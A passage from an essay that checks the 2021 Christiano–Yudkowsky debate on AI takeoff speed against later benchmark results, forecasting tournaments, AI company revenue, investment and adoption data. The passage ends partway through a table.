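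One of Christiano's side predictions was more relevant to whether progress comes suddenly. He thought an AI that won gold would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky might expect a leap straight past human level, or at least give a perfect score a 50% chance. On those figures, a score of five out of six would favour Christiano by 80 to 50, or about two-thirds of a bit. Yudkowsky never confirmed the 50%, so this can't count towards the official score.

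Christiano's clearest mistake was underestimating the pace of progress. In November 2021 he guessed that in five years automated provers would solve about 10% of the problems on the Olympiad's shortlist, excluding geometry and one type of inequality. DeepMind's systems solved three of the five non-geometry problems in the 2024 contest, more than two years before the five years were up.

### The MATH benchmark

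In September 2021, Cotra had suggested a different test: scores on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time had scored 6.9%. Cotra expected Yudkowsky to be willing to bet that scores would rise faster than Christiano predicted. According to Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky declined because he suspected that he and Christiano would both start from the same trend line.

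Christiano described how he would make the forecast but never gave a number. He would look at how fast scores rose with model size, estimate how much larger models would become, and allow for hard problems, on which scores can stay flat for a long time before they climb.

A month earlier, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had published forecasts he commissioned on several benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best MATH score to reach 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and not to pass 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in the last days of June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast.

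Minerva's score on MATH depended on more than its size. PaLM, which Google used to build Minerva, had the same 540 billion parameters and scored 8.8%. Extra training on mathematical and scientific text raised the score to 33.6%, and taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised it to 50.3%. Cotra and Christiano had both said that a big break in the relation between model size and performance would be evidence for Yudkowsky, so he would probably have won a bet on MATH.

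That would have been better evidence about suddenness than the Olympiad medal. But MATH was only 15 months old, and few people had tried hard to improve scores on it. Christiano expected big gains when a large company first put serious effort into a neglected problem, as DeepMind had done with Go.

Steinhardt's forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, though by much less, expecting about 57% when the best model reached 67.5%. But they overestimated how quickly image models would become resistant to deliberately misleading pictures.

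### Forecasting tournaments

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, included four questions about AI benchmarks whose answers are now known. They covered MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and an Olympiad gold medal. Some participants were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and others were experts on the risks it covered. Both groups underestimated progress on all four questions. On average, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%.

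Their Olympiad forecasts can be compared with the bet, though the exact terms differed. In the table, a positive number means the forecaster did better than Christiano's final forecast of 8%.

| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Bits compared with Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% | −1.8 |
| Christiano's earlier estimate, 2021 | Under 4% | −1 or worse |
| Christiano's final estimate | 8% | 0 |
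| Experts, 2022 | 8.6% | +0.1 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | +1 |
| A commenter on the bet, 2022 | 30% | +1.9 |

Christiano had told Yudkowsky that he expected to beat superforecasters on most questions about machine learning. Yudkowsky said he would give Christiano credit for this, even on questions where they agreed, because it would show that Christiano's style of thinking worked at all (Christiano and colleagues). By that standard, Christiano did well on the Olympiad. He gave the outcome more than three times the probability that the superforecasters did, and he made his forecast earlier. Yudkowsky gave it seven times the superforecasters' probability.

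Forecasts for 2025 were much closer. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted that year's best scores on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
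| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the starting scores to about 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Late respondents' forecasts for FrontierMath were therefore less impressive than they look.

The largest error was on Cybench. Some respondents had ignored the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores. On a logistic scale, which gives more weight to a percentage point near the ends of the range, the 2022 error on MATH was almost twice as large as the Cybench error.

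The respondents were worse at forecasting consequences outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and about 0.6% did.

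The pattern of forecasters' errors matters as much as how often they are wrong. If their forecasts are too low on nearly every question, they probably underestimated the rate of progress, which could still be smooth. If most forecasts are close but a few are far too low, progress looks more like the upward breaks from the trend that Yudkowsky expected. The 2022 tournament fits the first pattern. In the 2025 survey, only the Cybench result looks much like such a break, and it isn't a very large one.

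Forecasters may have improved because they learned from earlier mistakes, or because they had better trends to extrapolate. The survey also attracted people who were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. But respondents who expected this by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

### From weak player to champion

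Yudkowsky made one general prediction about the years before dangerous AI. He said AI would take less and less time to go from barely being able to do a narrow task to surpassing the best people at it. He thought this transition had already been faster in Go than in chess.

Christiano didn't disagree. He suggested measuring how long AI takes to get from the level of a weak human to that of a strong one, and offered to forecast the time from a median high-school student to an Olympiad medallist. He expected it to take years, not decades, in all such cases.

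The dates in the table are rough, because nobody has a common scale for these fields.

| Field | Weak or average competitor | Strong competitor | Beats the best people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1967 | 1983 | 1997 |
| Go | About 1980 | 2012 | 2016 |
| Mathematics | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Programming contests | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |

Yudkowsky's own example depends on the starting point. A chess program first competed with people in tournaments in 1967, and Deep Blue beat the world champion 30 years later. Go programs played like strong amateurs in 2012. If they had gained one stone a year, they would have been near the level of a complete beginner in 1980, so the whole progression took about 36 years, longer than in chess. Only the last part was faster in Go, taking four years after 2012, compared with 14 years in chess after a program reached master level in 1983.

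Mathematics and programming fit the prediction much better. On the MATH benchmark, a computer science student who wasn't especially fond of mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90%. AI passed the first score with Minerva in mid-2022 and the second with o1 in 2024. The table counts AI as overtaking the best mathematicians with the Riemann proof, though those mathematicians may still be better at other parts of their work.

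In February 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode did about as well as the average entrant in online programming contests, and in late 2023 a successor beat an estimated 85% of entrants. In September 2025, about three and a half years after AlphaCode, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the main university contest, where the best human team solved 11.

Yudkowsky's prediction has therefore held up well, except for the early years of Go. But mathematics and programming improved through the same models and reasoning training, so they are closer to one new observation than two. Christiano's forecast of years instead of decades was also right, so these results give little reason to favor either man's view.

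Yudkowsky had foreseen that both men would claim this trend as support for their views. He said it would be a test only if Christiano predicted that the times would stay constant. But Christiano had no reason to predict this, because he also expected AI progress to speed up.

In his most distinctive version, Yudkowsky expected that once AI was replacing most programmers paid $50,000 a year, it would very soon replace most of those who earned as much as a top Go player. Contest results don't test this, because employers need people who can do more than solve set problems.

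### Forecasts that never became bets

Christiano won a smaller exchange in November 2021, the same month as the Olympiad argument, over EfficientZero, an Atari program that Yudkowsky had thought might refute him. Gwern then estimated that it needed about a quarter as much play as a comparable version of DeepMind's earlier program. Christiano and Yudkowsky weren't certain of the estimate, but they agreed that a fourfold gain in two years did not challenge the gradualist view. Yudkowsky conceded "a Bayes point" because he had allowed for a big jump and Christiano had expected none. The point is small, but it bears more directly on suddenness than the Olympiad result does.

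A riskier prediction of Christiano's has done less well. He said he would be surprised if a clever innovation in a well-developed field improved results more than quadrupling spending on computing power. He expected these gains to shrink, so that in a few years even a fourfold gain would be very surprising. Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the Transformer's.

Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training was about a tenfold gain, well over Christiano's limit. He could answer that he meant innovations that took little effort compared with earlier work on the problem, and that reasoning training was a major project at a leading company. He had also suggested, a day or so earlier, that an important task might see one innovation worth a tenfold increase in model size. Even so, this is one of the clearer results against him. It comes from the same event as the kink in programming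 and mathematics, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis before world output was growing at a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky gave a 40% to 65% chance that AI would prove it before the end of the world, with the lower figure applying if the world ended within about five years. These aren't quite forecasts of the same event, but if they were, an AI proof would favour Yudkowsky by between 1.2 to one and two to one. Christiano also said at the time that a proof before rapid growth wouldn't surprise him much.

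Yudkowsky also asked Christiano for some quick predictions about 2024. Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having fully self-driving cars. If Tesla failed, he gave its competitor Waymo only a 10% chance of operating in about half of big American cities. Tesla failed, and Waymo was still in only a few cities. He expected machine translation to be as good as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing quickly, at roughly a cent a word. He was about right on quality, but OpenAI's GPT-4o could translate text that year for less than a hundredth of a cent a word. Christiano had warned that he wasn't thinking hard about these answers, and none of them distinguishes between the two views of takeoff.

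In 2021 he wrongly forecast that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, would fall in value relative to other companies that stood to gain from AI. By October 2025 Nvidia was worth $5 trillion, about six times as much as in late 2021, while Microsoft, Alphabet and the chipmaker TSMC had each less than tripled in value.

Christiano's mistake about Nvidia is evidence against his claim that he would outperform Yudkowsky on almost any quantity, but it is weak evidence about takeoff. He correctly expected AI companies as a group to become much more valuable but misjudged which one would gain most.

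### Betting on many trends at once

A single unlikely event is a poor test because it usually doesn't happen, and its failure to happen earns hardly any credit. Christiano worked out what a group of such bets could do. Suppose he gives each of eight independent events a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gives each a 12% chance. If none of them happens, the evidence favours Christiano by

(0.96 ÷ 0.88)⁸ ≈ 2.

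If exactly one happens, the result favours Yudkowsky by about 1.6 to 1. Both men therefore have something substantial to gain, which wasn't true of the Olympiad bet.

A group of bets also suits Yudkowsky's view better than a single bet, since he expected breaks but couldn't say where. Cotra suggested choosing a set of performance measures and betting on how many would break upward from their trend with model size within two or three years.

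Suppose Christiano and Yudkowsky had chosen 20 independent trends, each with a 5% chance of breaking upward on Christiano's view and a 15% chance on Yudkowsky's. Neither gave these figures.

| Trends that break upward | Which view it favours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Christiano's | 9.2 |
| 1 | Christiano's | 2.8 |
| 2 | Yudkowsky's | 1.2 |
| 3 | Yudkowsky's | 4.1 |
| 4 | Yudkowsky's | 14 |

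Almost any of these results would be more informative than the Olympiad medal. The bet would also test the two men's disagreement about how often trends break, and would depend much less on what either knew about school mathematics.

Yudkowsky agreed with the idea in principle but doubted that they could settle the terms. He was nervous about how Christiano would define a break. He also expected trends in benchmark scores to continue more reliably than trends in real ability, because developers work to raise the scores. Christiano replied that he would take the bet if anyone could find a way to count the breaks, but nobody drew up a list.

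If all 20 trends on the list had been benchmarks in mathematics and programming, reasoning training might have broken ten of them at once. The formula would then have favoured Yudkowsky by more than 19,000 to one because of a single discovery. A better list would have mixed benchmarks with quantities that Christiano had offered to forecast, such as progress in robotics, wages and the price of computing power. It would also have been better to count breaks with a common cause as one.

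The deadline would also have mattered, because a two-year bet made in September 2021 would have ended a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

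## Revenue and investment

Revenue was a weaker test of the two views because, as Yudkowsky argued, regulators and slow customers could hold income down even while AI improved in jumps. But Christiano gave a rough dollar forecast for AI coding tools, which hardly anyone regulates. He also described the investment boom he expected before takeoff, and by late 2026 there was enough data to check both predictions.

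### What OpenAI and Anthropic earned

OpenAI took in about $30 million in 2022 and released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic began selling its Claude models in 2023. The table shows each company's annualized revenue.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | $0.09 billion |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | Over $20 billion | $9 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | About $40 billion | $68 billion |

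OpenAI's year-end figures come from its finance chief, Sarah Friar. Anthropic's come from the investment firm InterCapital, whose first figure is for January 2024. The last row shows each company's quarterly revenue multiplied by four. Anthropic reported $17 billion for the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI took in about $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026).

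Anthropic's annualized revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, but its revenue for the whole year was $4.59 billion, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *Anthropic IPO招股书曝光 2025财年营收达45.9亿美元* (2026). OpenAI's audited revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, though the company's annualized revenue was at least $20 billion at the end of the year.

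People sometimes annualize growth as well, with odder results. InterCapital quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026. Revenue that quarter was 2.3 times the previous quarter's. Amodei was probably giving a yearly rate, since a company that triples every quarter grows 81-fold in a year.

The two companies also count sales differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses, while OpenAI records only the remaining $80 as revenue on some of these sales (Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026)). In September 2026 many news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios later found that this figure included partner sales in full, as Anthropic's does, and was about $20 billion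 higher than it would be under OpenAI's usual method. The companies are therefore much closer in size than they appear in the table.

Accounting methods have less effect on growth rates. If partner sales rose from a quarter of Anthropic's business to half while its recorded revenue doubled, and partners kept 20% of those sales throughout, its revenue under OpenAI's method would still have grown by 89%.

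### Smooth by year and uneven by quarter

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. That is 3.6 doublings in 12 months, or an average of one every 3.3 months, but growth varied a lot from quarter to quarter.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth since last quarter | Doubling time at that pace | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
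| Q1 2025 | $0.37 billion | | | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79 billion | 111% | 2.8 months | |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | 78% | 3.6 months | |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | 45% | 5.6 months | |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | 133% | 2.5 months | 12.7 times |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | 2.3 months | 14.7 times |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | 5.4 months | 12.1 times |

*Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026) gives the revenue for the second quarter of 2025. The first-quarter figure is the remainder of the $1.16 billion that *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports for the first half of the year. The fourth-quarter figure is likewise the remainder of the annual total, so it is slightly uncertain.

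The yearly comparisons are steady. Revenue for the whole of 2025 was also about 12 times that of 2024. Quarter-to-quarter growth, however, ranged from 45% to 144%. A yearly comparison multiplies four quarterly ones together, so fast quarters offset slow ones. The same data can therefore look like a smooth exponential in the last column and like a jump in the first half of 2026 in the third column.

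By the AI Impacts formula, the jump in Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was very small. During 2025, revenue doubled about every 3.7 months. It then doubled two and a half times in the six months between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, which would have taken a little over nine months at the earlier pace. The fastest half-year on record therefore put Anthropic about three months ahead of its trend.

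The slowdown that followed is also easy to misread. In *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), Williams calls its cause the biggest open question about the company's finances and suggests that demand for its coding tool and other products may be nearing saturation. Price cuts explain little of the slowdown. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been 52% instead of 47%.

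An S-shaped curve, in which growth slows as a market fills up, fits Anthropic's revenue for the first three quarters of 2026 exactly. This is no evidence of saturation, because such a curve can be fitted to any three points if growth is slowing. The curve levels off at just under $20 billion a quarter. At the end of 2025, when growth had also been slowing, the same method would have given a ceiling of about $3 billion a quarter, and revenue passed that level within three months.

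One company's growth can also differ from the whole industry's. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, between five and six times as much as a year earlier. That is still very fast growth, but less than half of Anthropic's twelvefold rise. Since the two companies sell similar products, Anthropic probably gained some revenue that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

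### Christiano's forecast for coding tools

In September 2021, Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. He offered this tentatively, as an example of the kind of curve he expected. If revenue was $10 million in 2021, doubling every year would bring it to $320 million in 2026.

The most literal test is GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant from Microsoft that originally ran on Codex. Microsoft said in January 2024 that Copilot had over 1.3 million paying subscribers. The cheapest plan cost $100 a year, so at list prices subscribers were paying at least $130 million a year. Two later products grew much faster: Cursor, a code editor from the startup Anysphere, and Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having Claude write and run programs.

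| Date | Product | Annualized revenue | Forecast for that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | GitHub Copilot | At least $130 million | $80 million |
| January 2025 | Cursor | $100 million | $160 million |
| November 2025 | Cursor | $1 billion | $160 million |
| Late 2025 | Claude Code | $1 billion | $160 million |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | Over $2.5 billion | $320 million |

The Claude Code figures come from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* calls Claude Code the biggest driver of Anthropic's growth.

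Christiano was clearly wrong about the growth rate. In February 2026, Claude Code alone was earning about eight times his forecast for the year, a level that a market doubling every year would not have reached until 2029. To get from $10 million in 2021 to $2.5 billion in early 2026, revenue had to grow three- to fourfold a year.

Christiano did better on the shape of the curve, though how much better depends on whether one looks at a single product or the whole market. Claude Code went from nothing to $1 billion within six months of its launch, which looks like the sort of leap he said would surprise him. But programmers were already paying for Copilot and Cursor, and many used Claude through them. VentureBeat reported in August 2025 that these two tools were Anthropic's largest customers, and according to 金融界, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue that year. Claude Code's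 growth therefore came partly from programmers buying Claude directly from Anthropic instead of through other tools.

Suppose that all coding tools together were earning $400 million a year at the start of 2025 and $4 billion a year at the end. The first figure is a guess, and the second is roughly the sum for the three products. If the market had grown from $10 million a year at the end of 2021, it had been doubling about every seven months before 2025. The tenfold rise in 2025 would have taken nearly two years at that rate, so it came about one year early. This was a steep rise in an existing market, but much smaller than the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counted.

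Christiano had also said he expected usefulness and profit to rise smoothly, except for steps that depended on when companies chose to release products. A sudden success for one product fits this view well, but a tenfold rise across the whole market fits it less well. When he discussed machine translation in the comments, he expected its value to grow by a factor closer to two than ten each year.

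He also claimed there that almost all profits from AI would come from areas that had been almost as profitable in recent years. That has held up poorly for coding tools, which were a small business at the beginning of 2025 and a leading source of revenue for Anthropic a year later. However, his claim was about profit, and the largest profits from AI in these years went to Nvidia, which was already making money from AI chips in 2021.

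### How much Yudkowsky gained from the error

Yudkowsky said he might take a bet in which Christiano described how Codex would develop and Yudkowsky took "literally anything else but that" (Yudkowsky and Christiano). Yudkowsky would have won that bet easily. Christiano wanted to bet on whether revenue would finish above or below a set figure, since he didn't think he would be more surprised than Yudkowsky if the product failed. Christiano would presumably have bet against a very large rise, so he would probably have lost that bet too.

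Yudkowsky then suggested that Christiano should win if Codex income followed a smooth exponential, and he himself should win if it was jumpier. He asked how they could measure the difference, but they never settled on an answer. The Anthropic figures show why they needed one, because the choice between quarterly and yearly data could have decided the bet.

He deserves some credit for naming the right industry, since he gave coding tools and AI companions as examples of lightly regulated products whose income might jump. He loosely forecast that companions would be earning $1 billion a year before self-driving cars could drive freely on public roads, but he made no forecast for coding tools. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap within two years and programmers adopted it everywhere. Because his view allowed for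 both outcomes, either one would support it only a little.

AI companions have been a much smaller business so far. The app-data firm Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that dedicated companion apps would earn about $120 million that year, about an eighth of Cursor's annualized revenue by November. The estimate excludes revenue from people who use general chatbots for company. Yudkowsky listed a hundred-billion-dollar AI companion industry among the things that might exist by about 2031 if the world lasted that long, so it is too early to judge that remark.

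His more useful point was that earnings can understate value. A coding tool might save a programmer $1,000 of work a month while competition keeps its price at $100. If the tool improves until it saves $3,000 and rivals improve equally, the price may stay at $100, leaving revenue unchanged even though the value has tripled. Anthropic's $600 million in price cuts and discounts had a milder version of this effect, because customers got newer models for less money.

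This could hide a jump in usefulness from anyone who watched only revenue. But it can't explain Christiano's error, because revenue was far above his forecast and the true value would have been even higher.

Revenue can also jump without a jump in usefulness. If one coding tool is 5% better than another at the same price and switching is easy, most customers may move to it within months. The winning company's revenue could rise several times over, even though programmers got a tool that was only 5% better. Anthropic's burst of growth in early 2026 is therefore weak evidence that Claude's abilities jumped by as much. Its steady yearly growth is likewise weak evidence that Claude improved steadily.

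### The investment boom

Christiano expected investment to rise dramatically before AI took over AI research. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, he listed massive growth in chip manufacturing, wildly rising prices for its inputs, and speculative rises in the value of AI companies, which would fund more research. He also imagined Google alone spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. He thought this investment would be based largely on hopes of future profit, although AI revenue would probably be in the trillions by then too.

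Much of this had begun by 2026. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $130 billion on buildings and equipment in 2021 and about $400 billion in 2025. As of February 2026, they planned to spend around $650 billion that year, mostly on data centers. These totals include spending unrelated to AI, such as on Amazon's warehouses, but AI caused most of the increase.

Spending by these four companies has risen by 60% to 70% a year since 2024, and they had spent well over $1 trillion in total before the 2026 budgets began. This rise has been fast but not abrupt, and it is far from the jump to $1 trillion in a single year that would have moved Christiano towards Yudkowsky's view.

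The memory chip shortage matches his price forecast more closely than he could reasonably have expected. AI data centers need enormous amounts of memory, and manufacturers can't build new factories quickly. The market researcher IDC says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of the available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise about 29% in 2026 and phone and PC shipments to fall about 14%.

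In 2021 Christiano thought that new manufacturing capacity would go into computers while other production stayed roughly level, because converting existing factories would cost too much. That may well be right for goods like steel. But phones and data centers can compete for memory from the same factories, so AI reduced other production sooner than his general rule implied.

Valuations also rose as he expected. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in December 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026 they invested $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, more than OpenAI's, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). By October, the company was preparing to go public at an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

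When Christiano mentioned speculative valuations, Yudkowsky asked whether he meant higher than Tesla's or Bitcoin's. Yudkowsky's point was that both had risen sharply in price without much effect on the production of houses or steel, so high valuations alone needn't mean that AI is transforming the economy. Tesla and Bitcoin were each worth somewhat under $1 trillion that month, and Anthropic has since passed that level.

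Anthropic's value has risen mostly in line with its revenue, which suggests that speculation wasn't the main reason for the rise. Investors paid about $20 for each dollar of annualized revenue in December 2025, and about the same in May 2026, when the company was worth more than five times as much. The expected price in October works out at $22 to $29. Even so, a multiple of 20 makes sense only if investors expect a great deal more growth.

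Spending may be close to $50 billion on a single AI project, the lowest level at which Yudkowsky said he would concede much, but it is still some way below the higher levels he named. Anthropic has committed to spend $70 billion within 12 months, mostly on computing, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). It will soon pass the $50 billion threshold if one company's yearly computing counts as a project, but probably won't if only the training of a single model counts. The company's commitments for all future years total $895.4 billion, about a tenth of the $10 trillion that Yudkowsky would have counted as strong evidence for Christiano.

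In September 2021 Christiano expected the production of computer hardware and software, together with research on them, to reach 10% to 20% of GDP by the time AI took over the work of improving AI (Christiano and colleagues). Spending of $650 billion is about 2% of American GDP. That spending covers only part of what he meant, but the gap is large enough to matter. If AI took over its own improvement in the next few months, computing would be a much smaller share of the economy than he predicted.

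### Whether the spending reflects hope or use

A boom can happen because people use a technology or because investors expect them to. The strongest evidence for use is that Anthropic's customers pay about what it costs to serve them and develop new models, not counting staff pay in shares. Nolan reports that the company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges and pay in shares, its profit was 15% of third-quarter revenue, down from 19%.

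The much larger net losses in the headlines are a poor measure of demand. Most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion third-quarter net loss was an accounting charge that arose because notes that its investors can convert into shares had become more valuable.

OpenAI's position was weaker, at least in 2025, when its costs were $34 billion, about two and a half times its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it still had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, slightly more than its revenue for the quarter. Investors are covering the losses in the hope that sales will catch up with costs.

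The spending that hasn't happened yet depends most on hope. Anthropic's total commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and the $70 billion due within a year is slightly more than its annualized revenue. A draft prospectus from September listed $518 billion of computing commitments that Anthropic largely could not cancel (Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*). Williams concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions to recover the money. Its annualized revenue would pass $300 billion within a year if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, the slower of its two latest rates, but the company would soon be in serious trouble if growth stopped.

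Some of the same money may also be counted more than once. PitchBook (2026) notes that Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest shareholders and also the largest companies through which it earns revenue. They also sell it computing power. If Google invests $10 billion in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on Google's computers, Google's sales rise by $10 billion even if no outside customer has bought anything. This circular spending inflates the sales of cloud providers and chipmakers more than it inflates Anthropic's revenue, about 85% of which comes from businesses that use its models. But it could make demand for data centers look stronger than it is.

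PitchBook also compared each company's annualized revenue with its total capital, and found 37 cents per dollar at Anthropic and 16 cents at OpenAI. Anthropic's ratio understates how much revenue it has earned per dollar spent, because it still holds much of the money. Even so, the comparison fits Christiano's expectation that research spending would rarely produce something worth far more than it cost. Both companies have spent enormous sums to earn smaller ones, which would not surprise a gradualist who expected crowded, expensive competition.

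Investors became more doubtful about AI in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 5.5% to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Reuters reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending, what it would earn, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November.

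The decline supports the point Yudkowsky made using Evergrande as an example, that even heavily traded markets can react late and swing wildly. The worries behind the sell-off predated November 2026. Anthropic's filing that week showed slower growth and higher costs, but these changes were modest compared with the fall in chip shares. Investors can evidently move money in or out faster than the technology changes.

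The fall is much weaker evidence that AI has stopped progressing. The Nasdaq was still about 50% above its 2021 peak afterward, and the models released that autumn continued the trends described in earlier sections. A funding crisis could slow those trends, because developers depend on buying more chips each year. Neither man's view of takeoff rules out such a slowdown, but it would be a problem for forecasts that extrapolate spending, including Christiano's prediction of trillions.

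### Room for a later threshold

Christiano expected AI to generate large revenue before it became dangerous, and Yudkowsky's view allowed for this. In 2021, Christiano asked him whether he would be surprised if AI was a pretty big deal in ten years but there was still no "crazy AGI". Yudkowsky answered, "Mildly but not too surprising". He imagined that in that case people would have built many useful products in areas where AI could practise against itself or learn from huge collections of data. Programming is a fairly good example of such an area.

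The order of events matters more here than the date. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky gave a probability that AI companies would earn over $100 billion a year before anyone built an AI able to take over the world, but suppose Christiano's view implied 95% and Yudkowsky's 50%. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, which would favour Christiano's view by 1.9 to one. Yudkowsky's answer about AI in ten years makes a figure below 50% hard to justify for him, though a higher one would be easy to justify.

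After Christiano described an investment boom with trillions of dollars in spending and revenue, Yudkowsky said it all sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending is now approaching that scale, but revenue is only about $100 billion a year. If both reached the trillions before takeoff, that would be much stronger evidence for Christiano than the figures so far, and could justify a larger ratio.

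Even that wouldn't rule out a threshold. Yudkowsky wrote that on Christiano's view, nobody should be able to invest $1 billion in some odd corner of AI before anyone else had invested $100 million there. The boom has made such an investment easier to fund. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had access to $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit at the end of September 2026, so it could easily spend $1 billion on an unusual method. But with so many well-funded rivals searching for an advantage, somebody is also more likely to have tried the same method on a smaller scale first.

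Revenue also lags behind AI progress. Companies report it every three months, and it comes from models that developers finished earlier. If an AI began to improve itself explosively inside a laboratory, even over several weeks, that quarter's reported revenue might still come only from earlier models.

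## Adoption, regulation and economic output

OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $100 billion a year, just under 0.1% of world output. Yudkowsky thought friction, especially regulation, would keep AI's economic effects small. In Shulman and Yudkowsky, he called himself the one who expected "business-as-usual in GDP until shortly before the world ends".

Economic output has stayed on its usual path so far, as he predicted. But the obstacles to deployment haven't been quite the ones he stressed. AI has spread fairly quickly through some heavily regulated industries and slowly through some where the law hardly restricts it.

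### How many people and businesses use AI

Consumers, who need no license or manager's approval to try a chatbot at home, adopted them very fast. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI put its total at 1.2 billion in September 2026, about one in seven people alive, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Growth has slowed from eightfold in about two years to about 50% in the year after.

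Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. In September 2023 the US Census Bureau began asking a large sample of them whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% said yes at first and about 10% did by late 2025.

In November 2025 the Bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", and the share rose almost immediately to about 18%. Under the old wording, it had grown by 3.9 percentage points in a year (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*). The new wording therefore raised the measured share by about two years' worth of growth, although businesses hadn't suddenly changed what they did.

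Since then the share has risen from 17.3% to 24.6%. The latter figure is for early October 2026 and comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the Census data. At that pace the share doubles in about 21 months, compared with 3.6 months for METR's time horizons. Growth among large companies seemed to stop in 2025, when a widely shared chart showed their AI use falling. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, redrew the chart a year later and found that use had risen to 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees.

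Other surveys give much higher figures. Allen compares the Census results with a survey of individual workers and a survey of executives. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the Census Bureau also recalculated its figure to give more weight to firms with more employees.

| Survey | Date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
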